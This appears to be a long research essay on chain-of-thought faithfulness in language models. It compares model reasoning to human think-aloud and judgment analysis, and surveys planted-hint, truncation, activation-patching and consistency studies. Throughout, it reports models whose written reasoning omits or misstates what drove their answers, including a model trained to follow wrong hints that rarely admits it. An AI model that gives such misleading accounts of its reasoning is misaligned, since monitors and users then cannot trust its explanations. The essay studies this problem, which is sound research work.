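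A transcript of his thoughts would show that he never saw the repayment records of half the applicants, which the regression can't show. The regression is also correct, because across all the applicants a bad record and high debts each raise the chance of refusal from 0 to 50%. But only the transcript shows that the record made no difference for an applicant with low debts.

A transcript alone doesn't show whether a cue affected a decision, or by how much. The officer might mutter that an applicant has moved house a lot, for example, without giving it any weight. Rules taken from a person's account also don't necessarily predict better than a weighted sum, as Hoffman found with the psychologist who described elaborate patterns. Process tracing is most useful for finding out what someone considered and in what order, and regression for finding out how much each cue changed the decisions.

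### A transcript that the model reads back

Like a think-aloud transcript, a chain of thought concerns one case and comes before the answer. But in Ericsson and Simon's theory, speech is a by-product of thinking that would have happened anyway, whereas a language model can use its text as working memory.

The blogger nostalgebraist emphasizes this point in a 2024 essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. If a model writes a long string of dots instead of a chain of thought, it usually loses the benefit of reasoning before answering. Researchers can train a model to benefit from dots, but dots can't carry a result from one step of a calculation to the next.

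On an easy question, though, the model may have settled on an answer before it writes anything. The same internal computation then produces both the chain and the answer, and the chain doesn't influence the answer. The chain may still be accurate, like a letter the loan officer writes the next day, or it may be a justification the model would have adapted to fit any answer.

Interrupting a chain of thought can show whether the answer is already settled. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions about common sense, logic and science. They stopped the models after each step of reasoning, told them to answer at once, and recorded the probability each model assigned to its eventual answer. The final answer differed from the initial one in 25% of cases for models trained to follow instructions, 24% for models trained to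 reason at length, and 65% for distilled models, which developers train to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model.

Instruction-following models were usually about as confident before the chain as after it, except on hard science questions. Distilled models typically became more confident as they wrote, often with a jump near the end. A chain that leaves the answer unchanged may still have been useful, since a person can also consider the alternatives and return to a first guess. One of the reasoning models, QwQ-32B, often wavered during the chain and then gave its original answer.

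Lewis-Lim and colleagues also looked at cases where a planted hint had changed the answer. Some distilled models wrote chains that never mentioned the hint, yet their confidence in the hinted answer rose as they wrote. Those chains helped to produce the answer but omitted a reason for it. Some reasoning models wrote chains that attributed the answer to the hint, but these models had been confident in that answer from the start, so their chains named a cause of the answer but did not help to produce it.

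*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) presents evidence that some chains of thought are largely recitation. Models answered factual questions after seeing a document with a wrong answer. In one condition they had already answered the question, and in another they were told to rely on their own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model accepted the document's answer in one condition and rejected it in the other. The two chains of thought in each case were, on average, nearly as similar (0.784, where 1 means identical) as pairs that reached the same answer (0.817). Chains about unrelated questions scored 0.140.

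In one pair, the question was whether Tsutomu Seki is a politician. Both times, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that he is an astronomer who helped discover a comet and teaches guitar. In one reply it then allowed that another man of the same name might be a politician, and in the other it rejected the idea.

The facts in the text clearly did not determine the answer. But before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", where a model would state its reason for trusting one source over the other. The instructions also differed between conditions, which gave the models a legitimate reason to answer differently. The results are therefore weaker evidence of rationalisation than the similarity scores suggest.

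The same study offers some support for Ericsson and Simon's distinction. Three of the models wrote private reasoning before the requested explanation. Between opposite answers, the private reasoning was less similar (a score of 0.709) than the explanations were (0.787). Most of this difference came from only 13 of the pairs from one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Cutting and corrupting the text

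Researchers can change a sentence in a language model's chain of thought and let the model carry on from there, which they cannot do with a person's thoughts. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains short or added mistakes to them, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after half of its chain as after all of it, the second half did not affect the answer. The models relied heavily on the chain for some tasks and not at all for others.

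A model that ignores a corrupted chain of thought isn't necessarily unfaithful. In an essay, nostalgebraist asks the reader to imagine that an experimenter takes control of your voice and makes you say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. The experimenter then starts the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is..." and gives you back your voice to finish it. If you say "French", you contradict what you were made to say, and a test that counts ignoring the chain as unfaithful would conclude that you had hidden your real reasons. To pass the test, you would have to say "Italian", which you know is false.

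This objection is convincing within its scope. If the model ignores the mistake, it did not need that step to reach its answer, but its original chain may still have been accurate. The test measures the chain's influence on the answer, and calling that faithfulness confuses the two.

Even as a measure of influence, the result depends on how capable the model is. Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its chains more than both smaller and larger models did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic, 2024) reproduced this pattern under some conditions with three other families of models. But a weak model that tends to pick option A will often give the same answer with and without a chain, so it appears to ignore its reasoning. When Bentham and colleagues corrected for such habits, the small models looked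 much less unfaithful. The corrected measure also tracked the models' accuracy closely (R² = 0.74), so much of what it measured may have been ability.

### Easy and hard tasks

If models ignore their chains mainly when they don't need them, they should rely on them more on hard tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this with questions that a model had already answered correctly. They put an error into one step of the chain, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model could carry on as if the error weren't there, point it out and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

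The table shows how often two models followed the error on school mathematics problems, exam questions from many subjects, and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy is how often the model answered correctly without interference.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B accuracy | Gemma-2-9B followed the error | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% | 55.3% | 12.4% |
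| Exam questions | 74.8% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| Difficult reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 65.5% |

The errors in the mathematics problems were of different kinds from those in the other questions, which might have explained the pattern, so Jia and Mu also changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems. Gemma followed these errors 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the same kind of error in school mathematics. Among the exam questions, which all had the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a subject called global facts.

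Two people checked a random sample of Gemma's replies and found that it had followed the error in 24% of the difficult reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels for the same sample. They found rates of 15% for exam questions and 0% for school mathematics, so the trend remained but was less steep.

A distilled reasoning model was an exception. It followed only 5.1% of the errors in school mathematics, 2.7% in exam questions and 16.8% in difficult reasoning, although it was less accurate than Gemma on all three. Jia and Mu think its training made it more likely to check its work. How much a model relies on its text therefore depends on more than difficulty.

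Following an error on a hard question also doesn't show that a model was relying on its chain all along, since it may just be unable to tell that the step is wrong. Similarly, a student who accepts a teacher's mistaken line of algebra might have worked without writing any steps if left alone. Jia and Mu limit their claim to whether the text constrains the answer, and they accept that a model can ignore a corrupted chain even if the original chain accurately described its computation.

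### Changing the activations

Another drawback of editing the text is that the model can detect the edit. A less detectable method is to change the model's activations, the numbers its network computes at each layer for each piece of text. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing* (September 2026), Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane applied both methods to the same reasoning steps.

Their puzzles used invented names so that a model could not rely on remembered facts. Suppose a prompt says that Zorp's mentor is Grunkum, Grunkum's rival is Tavel and Bliven's rival is Oster, and asks for the rival of Zorp's mentor. The model writes "Grunkum" as its first step and then answers "Tavel". The researchers change "Grunkum" to "Bliven", delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model uses the written step, it should now answer "Oster".

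To test the same step by activation patching, researchers run a second prompt in which Zorp's mentor is Bliven, and save the activations where the model writes "Bliven". They then rerun the original prompt and, at one layer, replace the activations for "Grunkum" with the saved ones. The text still reads "Grunkum", so if the answer changes to "Oster", the model was using the activations at that step to reach it.

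With Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, text editing produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and patching in 76.9%. On matched items the difference was 11.4 points. Only the text edit worked in 111 cases, and only the patch worked in 14. When the researchers put the same activations at a random point in the text, the answer changed as predicted only 11.3% of the time, so the effect of patching was specific to the step.

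Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the written steps matter, and that its scores are best read as upper limits. That is reasonable, but patching may also be too weak, which would explain some of the gap. It replaces the activations at only one layer, so the model can still get information about the original word from other layers. When the researchers patched the fact in the prompt that the step depended on, the answer changed as predicted in only 83% of cases, also below the score for text editing. By either method, most of the steps influenced the answer.

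The gap between the methods was 20.2 points on two-step puzzles and 6.6 points on six-step ones. Patching changed Qwen3-4B's answer about equally often at every length, but it changed the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's answer in 68.4% of cases on two-step puzzles and 29.7% on six-step ones. This seems to contradict Jia and Mu, who found that the text matters more when a model is struggling.

The two studies may be compatible, because they count different things. Jia and Mu count any wrong answer as following the error, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count only the one answer that the changed step implies. To reach that answer, the model has to get all the remaining steps right. A model near the limit of its ability makes more mistakes of every kind, which would raise its score on Jia and Mu's test and lower it on the other. This can't be the full explanation, since Jia and Mu found that models that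 went wrong did tend to repeat words from the planted error. But because ordinary mistakes could affect both scores, neither study settles how difficulty affects a model's reliance on its own unaltered reasoning.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They recorded which features were active when a model answered a question directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. Then they removed the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

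Removing the shared features lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. So the direct answer depended on concepts that were also active after the chain. However, the number of features the two runs shared was a poor guide to how much those features mattered. Wang and colleagues considered only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the chain, which leaves out the cases in which the chain had the most effect on the answer.

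Some of the influential concepts never appeared in the text. For example, a feature for Chinese-to-English translation was active inside the model during one question about Chinese folk culture, but the chain of thought did not mention it. Few readers would want it mentioned, so an explanation can leave out part of the computation without hiding anything a reader would call a reason.

### The comparison with people

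Barez and colleagues liken unfaithful chains of thought to human rationalisation. They cite Nisbett and Wilson's evidence that people often give plausible but wrong explanations of their own behaviour, and research on patients whose brain hemispheres had been disconnected. In these patients, when the hemisphere without speech started an action, the speaking hemisphere made up a reason for it. A language model also computes many things in parallel but writes one thing after another, so its text may describe an orderly sequence of steps that the computation did not follow. Barez and colleagues call parts of this comparison speculative and do not claim that models think like people.

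One of their examples suits the comparison well, but only because it is an explanation given afterwards and not a chain of thought. Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by recalling roughly what such numbers add up to. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as schools teach. Ericsson and Simon would expect much the same from a person asked about an automatic step.

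Another of their examples does concern text written before the answer. A model calculates that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct figure of 13 in its next step without mentioning the change. The 13 didn't come from the written calculation. But a person thinking aloud might also misspeak and carry on with the right number in mind, so even this example doesn't show that the rest of the chain is a rationalisation.

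In the essay, nostalgebraist draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with people. Many things influence any serious decision, people are unaware of some of them, and listing them all would take far too long. Nobody expects a human explanation to be complete, so it is odd to dismiss a model's reasoning because it leaves something out. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) makes a similar argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether chains contain enough information for developers to monitor models, not whether they contain everything. Its experiments suggested that they might contain enough.

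The reply works against anyone who demands a complete account, but less well when the missing influence is one a reader would care about. A loan officer doesn't have to mention that he was tired, but if an applicant's religion changed his decision, leaving it out makes his letter seriously misleading. It also isn't very reassuring that people leave things out too, given how poorly many experts' accounts match their decisions.

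A chain of thought is better compared with someone thinking aloud on paper, who may be working out an answer or writing up one she already has. Both sides also tend to compare it with rationalisations and everyday explanations, but those usually come after a decision, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and can change it. Training can also reward a model for text that looks good, which has no close parallel in people, and nostalgebraist expects chains to become unfaithful when training discourages models from revealing their reasoning.

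Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards should also lead to different errors. People who think aloud say only what they are attending to, so they are more likely to leave influences out than to claim too many, which is what the GPs did. If chains of thought resemble thinking aloud, omissions should be the more common error in them too.

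## What do tests for omitted influences show?

Researchers usually look for omissions in chains of thought by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to one of the options, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". They keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option and count how many of those chains of thought include the hint as a reason for the answer. If 30 of 100 chains do, the admission rate is 30%, and the other 70 seem to contain an omission.

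Omitted influences are easier to test for in models than in people. A doctor who has judged a patient can't judge the same patient afresh with one fact removed, so researchers have to infer that fact's influence from the doctor's judgments of many other patients. A model has no memory of the earlier question unless someone puts it in the prompt, so researchers can ask again without the fact and compare the two answers directly. But the test covers only the one cue the experimenters chose and reveals little about how the model weighs anything else.

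Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Cornish and Rogers, 2025) describes two of their experiments, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one, the prompt began with worked examples whose options were reordered so that the right answer was always (A). In the other, the prompt suggested an answer. Both cues made the models more likely to choose particular options, and the models defended those choices with plausible arguments that rarely mentioned the cue.

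### What reasoning models admit

Neither of those models was a reasoning model. The best-known results for reasoning models are in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which covers the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were innocuous, such as a professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. Averaged over all hint types, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

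Chains of thought that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions. But Anthropic points out that none of the questions was hard enough to require a chain of thought. On a task that did require one, a model might be unable to avoid mentioning its real reasons.

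In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded Claude during training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. Claude learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but it admitted this less than 2% of the time in most of the test settings. For example, if a question asks which of four things increases the risk of cancer and the hint points to fish, a model trained this way might argue at length for fish without mentioning the hint. These omissions are hard to dispute, because a model that picks the hinted wrong answer almost every time must be following the hint. However, the training may have made hint-following automatic, so the 2% figure may not apply to ordinary models.

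Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found higher rates when the hint was a professor's opinion. R1 admitted the opinion's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for V3, a DeepSeek model built on the same base but without R1's reasoning training. Chua and Evans tested seven cues. The table gives the admission rates for three reasoning models and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model.

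| Cue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 7% | 47% | 68% | 59% |
| Black square marking the answer | 3% | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| White square marking the answer | 3% | 14% | 32% | 22% |
| Long argument for one option | 0% | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| Answer inserted as the model's own | 0% | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 0% | 14% | 49% | 25% |
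| User asks "Are you sure?" | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

The rates vary so much between cues that no single figure describes a model. Chua and Evans speculate that models treat some influences as more acceptable to mention than others. For example, a professor's opinion is a respectable reason for choosing an answer, but giving in because a user asked "Are you sure?" is not.

Chua and Evans also suspect that training explains why the other models admit so little. Developers often train such models on ratings of the whole reply, including the chain of thought, and a rater may dislike a reply that admits to copying someone else's answer. When they had GPT-4o rate replies that reached the same answer, it preferred those that didn't admit the cue 63% to 71% of the time, not counting ties. This is only indirect evidence, because GPT-4o stood in for the reward systems that developers use.

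### Contradictions without a planted hint

Few users include answers in their questions, so tests that plant hints could misrepresent ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for omissions without planting hints. They asked 15 models pairs of questions that differed only in the order of the two things compared, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The correct answer was yes to one question in each pair and no to the other.

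One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered no, reasoning in one reply that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no 63% of the time, although the correct answer is yes. One of those replies gave the reason that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. Each argument might convince someone who read it alone, but the model evidently didn't apply the same standard to both questions.

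Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question in 4,834 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one question than on the other. The model also had to lean towards yes or no on that type of question, and its errors had to be in that direction. By these criteria, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini and 0.37% for R1. The lowest figure was 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning limited to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). The figure was slightly higher with a limit of 64,000 tokens, because Claude made up reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had declined to answer under the lower limit.

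These percentages are not comparable with admission rates, which cover only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Arcuschin and colleagues divide by all pairs, including those the model answered consistently.

The contradictions may also arise because changing the order of a question changes which facts a model recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film in the first question and a different one in the second, each chain may accurately report the date the model used. Arcuschin and colleagues think a hidden bias is more likely, partly because they found signs of it inside the model before the reasoning began, but they call their evidence preliminary. If they are right, the omitted influence is a habit of the model rather than something in the prompt, so the model may have no way of knowing that it should mention it.

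### Where the cue appears and whether it helps

AI agents get much of their information from emails, files and search results rather than from the user's message. Gema and colleagues tested whether this affects what 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download) disclose when they tailor an answer to the user's preferences. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the user's politics appeared either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails, and either could arrive in the user's message or through a tool.

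All 15 models said they were tailoring their answer more often when the cue was in the user's message than when the same text came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also said so more often when the cue stated the preference outright than when they had to infer it. Telling models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed a related gap, in how often models matched the preference without saying so, for seven models and widened it for four.

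Some of the apparent omissions may be coincidences. Each preference had two sides, and the experiment used both equally often, so a model that ignored the cue but always took the same side would match the preference half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without a cue, but a model may still lean one way in the remaining cases. If models pay less attention to cues from tools, more of the matches with tool cues will be coincidences, and a chain of thought that rightly doesn't mention the cue will count as silent tailoring.

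Cornish and Rogers found that whether R1 mentions a hint also depends on whether the hint is right. They gave R1 445 logic puzzles, and in one condition added a developer's note saying that the correct answer was (A). R1 mentioned the note in 283 of the 299 cases where it was wrong (94.6%), but in only 2 of the 146 where it was right (1.4%).

These figures include every answer, not just those that changed, so they are not admission rates. R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without a hint, so a correct note could hardly have changed its answers, and failing to mention the note was not an omission in the usual sense. A wrong note contradicted R1's own solution, which gave it something to discuss, and R1 usually mentioned the note but kept its original answer. Wrong notes changed a correct answer in 31 cases, and R1 acknowledged the note in 30 of them.

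But the correct notes did affect how R1 worked. Without a note, it checked its solution or looked for an alternative in about 62% of puzzles. With a correct note, the figure fell to 45%, and with a wrong one it rose to almost 100%. R1 seems to have checked less because the note agreed with it, but it almost never said so in its chains of thought. A test that counts only changed answers would miss this influence.

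### What counts as admitting a hint

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the planted-hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The models' acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with their size. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the figure Anthropic had reported.

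Young's results for different hints also conflict with Anthropic's. In Anthropic's study, R1 acknowledged the more troubling hints less often than hints in general. In Young's, the models together acknowledged hints about unauthorised access 79.4% of the time and hints giving a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made them easier to mention, and the two studies may have used different versions of R1.

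The measured rate of admission also depends on how the chains are judged. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, applied three methods to the same 10,276 chains, all from cases in which the answer had changed to the hinted one. The simplest method, a search for phrases such as "the professor suggested", found admissions in 74.4% of the chains. Adding a panel of three language models to review the chains in which the search found nothing raised the figure to 82.6%. The third method, in which Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

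The methods' results differed most for the professor's opinion. The phrase search with the panel counted 97.3% of those chains as admissions, and Claude counted 53.9%. Only the search and panel found an admission in 883 cases, and only Claude did in two. A chain that begins "The professor believes the answer is B" and then argues for B on other grounds mentions the professor, but it isn't a clear admission that the professor's opinion changed the answer, and it may even imply that the opinion didn't.

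Young therefore asks whether R1 is 39% or 95% faithful. The higher figure comes from the search and panel. Claude's figure for the same chains is 74.8%, so 20 points of the difference are due to the method of judging. The remaining 36 points are the difference between Young's study and Anthropic's, and could come from the hints' wording, the model version or the judge's instructions. The method can also reverse comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the search and panel, but seventh by Claude.

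Which standard is better depends on the purpose. Someone monitoring a model for cheating may need the chain only to mention the answer key, since that is enough to prompt a closer look. An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her needs the chain to identify what made the difference. Young did not have people label the chains, so the study can't show which method was most accurate by either standard.

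### Switches the hint did not cause

A model may answer differently on a second run even without a hint, so some switches to the hinted option have nothing to do with the hint. If 250 of 1,000 answers switch to the hinted option, and 100 of those 250 chains admit the hint, the admission rate is 100/250, or 40%. But if 50 of those answers would have switched anyway, the hint caused only 200 switches. If all 100 admissions belong to those 200, the rate is 100/200, or 50%.

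The corrected rate of 50% is an upper limit. If the model also credited the hint in all 50 cases where it made no difference, it acknowledged only 50 of the 200 real influences, or 25%. Because no one can tell which switches were due to chance, the true rate could be anywhere from 25% to 50%.

Researchers can estimate how many switches happen by chance by asking the questions again without a cue. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers about 1% to 5% of the time for reasons other than the cue, while the cues usually changed 10% to 30% of answers. Chance could therefore account for anywhere from one in 30 switches, with a strong cue and a consistent model, to half of them, with a weak cue and an inconsistent model.

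Chance switches are harder to correct for when the hint points to the right answer. Researchers keep only the cases in which the model changed its answer to the hinted one, so its first answer was wrong. A capable model will often get such a question right on a second try even without the hint, so its chance switches will tend to land on the correct option. A correction that spreads chance switches evenly over the options will underestimate how many land there, and the model will seem to have hidden the influence of a hint that it didn't need.

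### Which answers researchers keep

Keeping only the answers that changed to match a hint also makes it harder to compare models. In Young's study, every model faced the same questions and hints, but 1,308 of Qwen3.5-27B's answers changed to match a text hint, compared with 554 of MiniMax-M2.5's. Their admission rates therefore cover different sets of questions. If MiniMax followed hints mainly when it was unsure, its rate would mostly cover questions it found hard, while Qwen's would include many easier ones.

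A model with a low admission rate also doesn't necessarily hide influences often. Suppose one model follows half of all hints and admits 80% of those it follows, while another follows a tenth and admits 40%. The second model has half the admission rate, but it silently follows a hint in only 6% of its answers (0.1 × 0.6), compared with 10% for the first (0.5 × 0.2). Gema and colleagues therefore report both the admission rate and the share of all answers that silently follow a hint.

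Some researchers keep only correct answers, which causes a different problem. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied this with arithmetic tasks. They made changes whose effect on the right answer they could calculate exactly, and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. If a model is more likely to pass this test on tasks that it also answers correctly, dropping the wrong answers will make it look more faithful than it is. The size of the error is

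Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Here A is 1 if the model passes the test and 0 if not, and C is 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 if not. Cov(A, C) is their covariance, which is positive when the model passes more often on questions it originally answered correctly than on those it got wrong, and P(C = 1) is the proportion of original answers that were correct.

For example, suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 tasks correctly, and passes the test on 560 of those 800 (70%) and on 80 of the other 200. Its pass rate over all the tasks is 640/1,000, or 64%, so keeping only correct answers overstates the pass rate by 6 percentage points. The formula gives the same result, because the covariance is 0.56 − 0.64 × 0.80 = 0.048, and dividing by 0.80 gives 0.06.

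Pan and Pan found an error in this direction for all four models they tested. It was 7.4 points for GLM-5.3, their main model. This figure does not apply to the planted-hint studies, which select answers by whether they changed, not by whether they were correct. But the same formula applies to any rule for dropping cases, with C standing for whether a case is kept. The error could then go in either direction.

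### Hints and newer models

Mayne and colleagues argue that the planted-hint test no longer works on leading models, because the hints don't mislead them as they did older models. They note that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore the hints reliably and that Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their own prediction test doesn't require the model to be misled.

The test still works in some cases. The models Young tested, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026, followed between 20% and 45% of the hints on average. Newer Claude models also follow some hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. But when a model resists most hints, researchers have few answers to study. If only 20 of 1,000 answers change to the hinted one and ten of their chains of thought include an admission, the admission rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 30% to 70%. If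 ten answers would have changed by chance alone, half of the sample doesn't reflect the hint's influence.

Another obstacle is that many of the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users only a summary of their reasoning. If a hint is missing from the summary, it may have been missing from the reasoning too, or it may have been lost in summarizing. Young's results suggest how much readers of condensed text can miss. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are usually short and may leave out most of the reasoning without any intention to hide it.

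### Incomplete or unfaithful?

A chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that planted-hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the chains failed the hint test. They then ran other tests on those chains, such as replacing the whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the chains they could examine passed at least one of these other tests.

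Those other tests measure whether the text influences the answer, not whether it describes the influences on the answer. A chain that helps move the model towards the hinted option passes them, even if readers couldn't tell from it that there was a hint. These results are good evidence that the chains influenced the answers, but they don't show that the chains adequately explained them.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance was nearly 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the two other models. They interpret the increase with more chains as a sign that many omissions are due to a lack of space. But the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of chains anyway. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the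 hint, the chance for 16 chains would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%, and someone who read only one chain would miss the hint 87% of the time. More samples made little difference for hints in metadata or marked by black squares, so lack of space can't explain those omissions.

A hint may also work by influencing many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to recheck a step. Each choice might look reasonable, and the chain of thought might accurately record all of them without recording why they favoured one option. R1 checked less when it had a correct note, which fits this description. A model may also gain nothing by writing down a hint it can already see in the prompt. METR compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad, and people don't usually use a scratchpad to list everything that influenced them.

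This is a plausible explanation for many omissions, and it doesn't require any intent to deceive. But it makes them harder to catch, since a reader who checks every step may find nothing wrong.

### False claims

Planted-hint tests measure how often models fail to mention a hint that influenced them. Their admission rates don't count false claims, the error that researchers found most often in experts. A model that credited every hint it saw would score 100%, even if some of those hints had no effect on its answers.

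Chua and Evans partly checked for this. They calculated precision, which is the share of a model's admissions that came from cases where its answer really had moved, and combined it with the admission rate in a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × admission rate / (precision + admission rate)

For the professor's opinion, the Gemini reasoning model had the highest admission rate, 68%, but an F1 score of 36%. This implies a precision of about 24%, so in about three-quarters of the cases where Gemini said the professor's opinion had changed its answer, the answer had not changed. R1's F1 score of 61% implies a precision of about 63%. The language model that judged the chains may have misread some of these apparent false claims. In other cases, the professor's opinion may have strengthened an answer that the reasoning model would have given anyway.

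Even so, the model that seemed most candid about the professor also gave him undue credit most often. The comparison with thinking aloud would predict more omissions than false claims in chains of thought, but admission rates alone can't test that prediction.

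## What happens when judgment analysis is applied to language models?

A planted hint shows how a model treats one cue that an experimenter chose. Judgment analysis estimates the influence of every cue on a list, so it can detect false claims as well as omissions. Language models are convenient subjects for it because a model can judge many thousands of cases, whereas the Plymouth GPs judged about 130 patients each.

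### Captured weights without stated ones

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) invented 10,800 freelance software developers by combining attributes from a European job marketplace in every possible way, and paired each developer with 16 job descriptions. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how likely each of the 172,800 pairs was to lead to a hire, on a ten-point scale. It rated every pair three times, and its ratings varied for only 2.48% of the pairs, which makes it more consistent than most doctors are when they see the same patient twice.

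A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the ratings, compared with about 64% in a typical study of people. A more flexible statistical model raised this only to 93%. Too little experience lowered a developer's rating by 2.25 points, no track record on the marketplace by 1.2, and the wrong technical skills by 0.7. Asking for less money than the client offered also lowered the rating. Names that suggested a woman or an Arab man changed the average rating by at most 0.002 points.

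The averages hid small differences in how Gemini treated each group. For men with Arabic-sounding names, inexperience lowered the score by 0.071 points less than for other men, but having no track record lowered it by 0.068 points more. The weights also depended on the task. When Gemini ranked developers side by side, it relied more on skills and on personal characteristics such as gender.

Hoffmann and colleagues prompted Gemini to explain each rating briefly, and they quote a few of the explanations. One is that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", which fits the penalty for low rates. But they did not count how often the explanations mentioned each attribute, so their results don't show whether Gemini's stated reasons matched its weights.

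Researchers can also apply judgment analysis to models that grade other models' work. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models pick the better of two replies in 50,013 pairs. The models also compared the replies on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each attribute influenced each model's overall choices.

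Even when two models preferred different replies, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They differed more in how they weighted the attributes, and the average correlation between two models' weights was 0.609. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. But these models also disagreed about some important attributes. They agreed only 66.0% of the time on which reply had the more correct final answer.

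Each model's weights were very stable, with estimates from separate halves of the data implying reliabilities between 0.911 and 0.986. By the attenuation formula, a model that stated its weights perfectly would have an expected correlation of at least √0.911, or 0.95, with its captured weights. The corresponding figure for the GPs on the cholesterol task was about 0.91. Noise in the captured weights would therefore be a poor explanation for a model's correlation falling far below 0.95. However, Cao and colleagues did not ask the models to state their weights, so they could not calculate this correlation.

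One of their experiments suggests that a model's instructions don't reliably indicate its weights either. They told four models to consider six attributes, chosen to bring the models' choices closer to a set of reference answers. This made Qwen3.5-4B agree with the reference answers more often, but its captured weights moved further from the ones that best predicted those answers. If such a model repeated its instructions as its reasons, those reasons could easily be an inaccurate account of how it was judging.

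### The attribute a model names

Freedman and Toni collected both stated reasons and captured weights. They had a model choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on each of four attributes, and was better than the other option on at least one. The model had to reply in a single line with its choice and the attribute that mattered most, such as "A. Safety."

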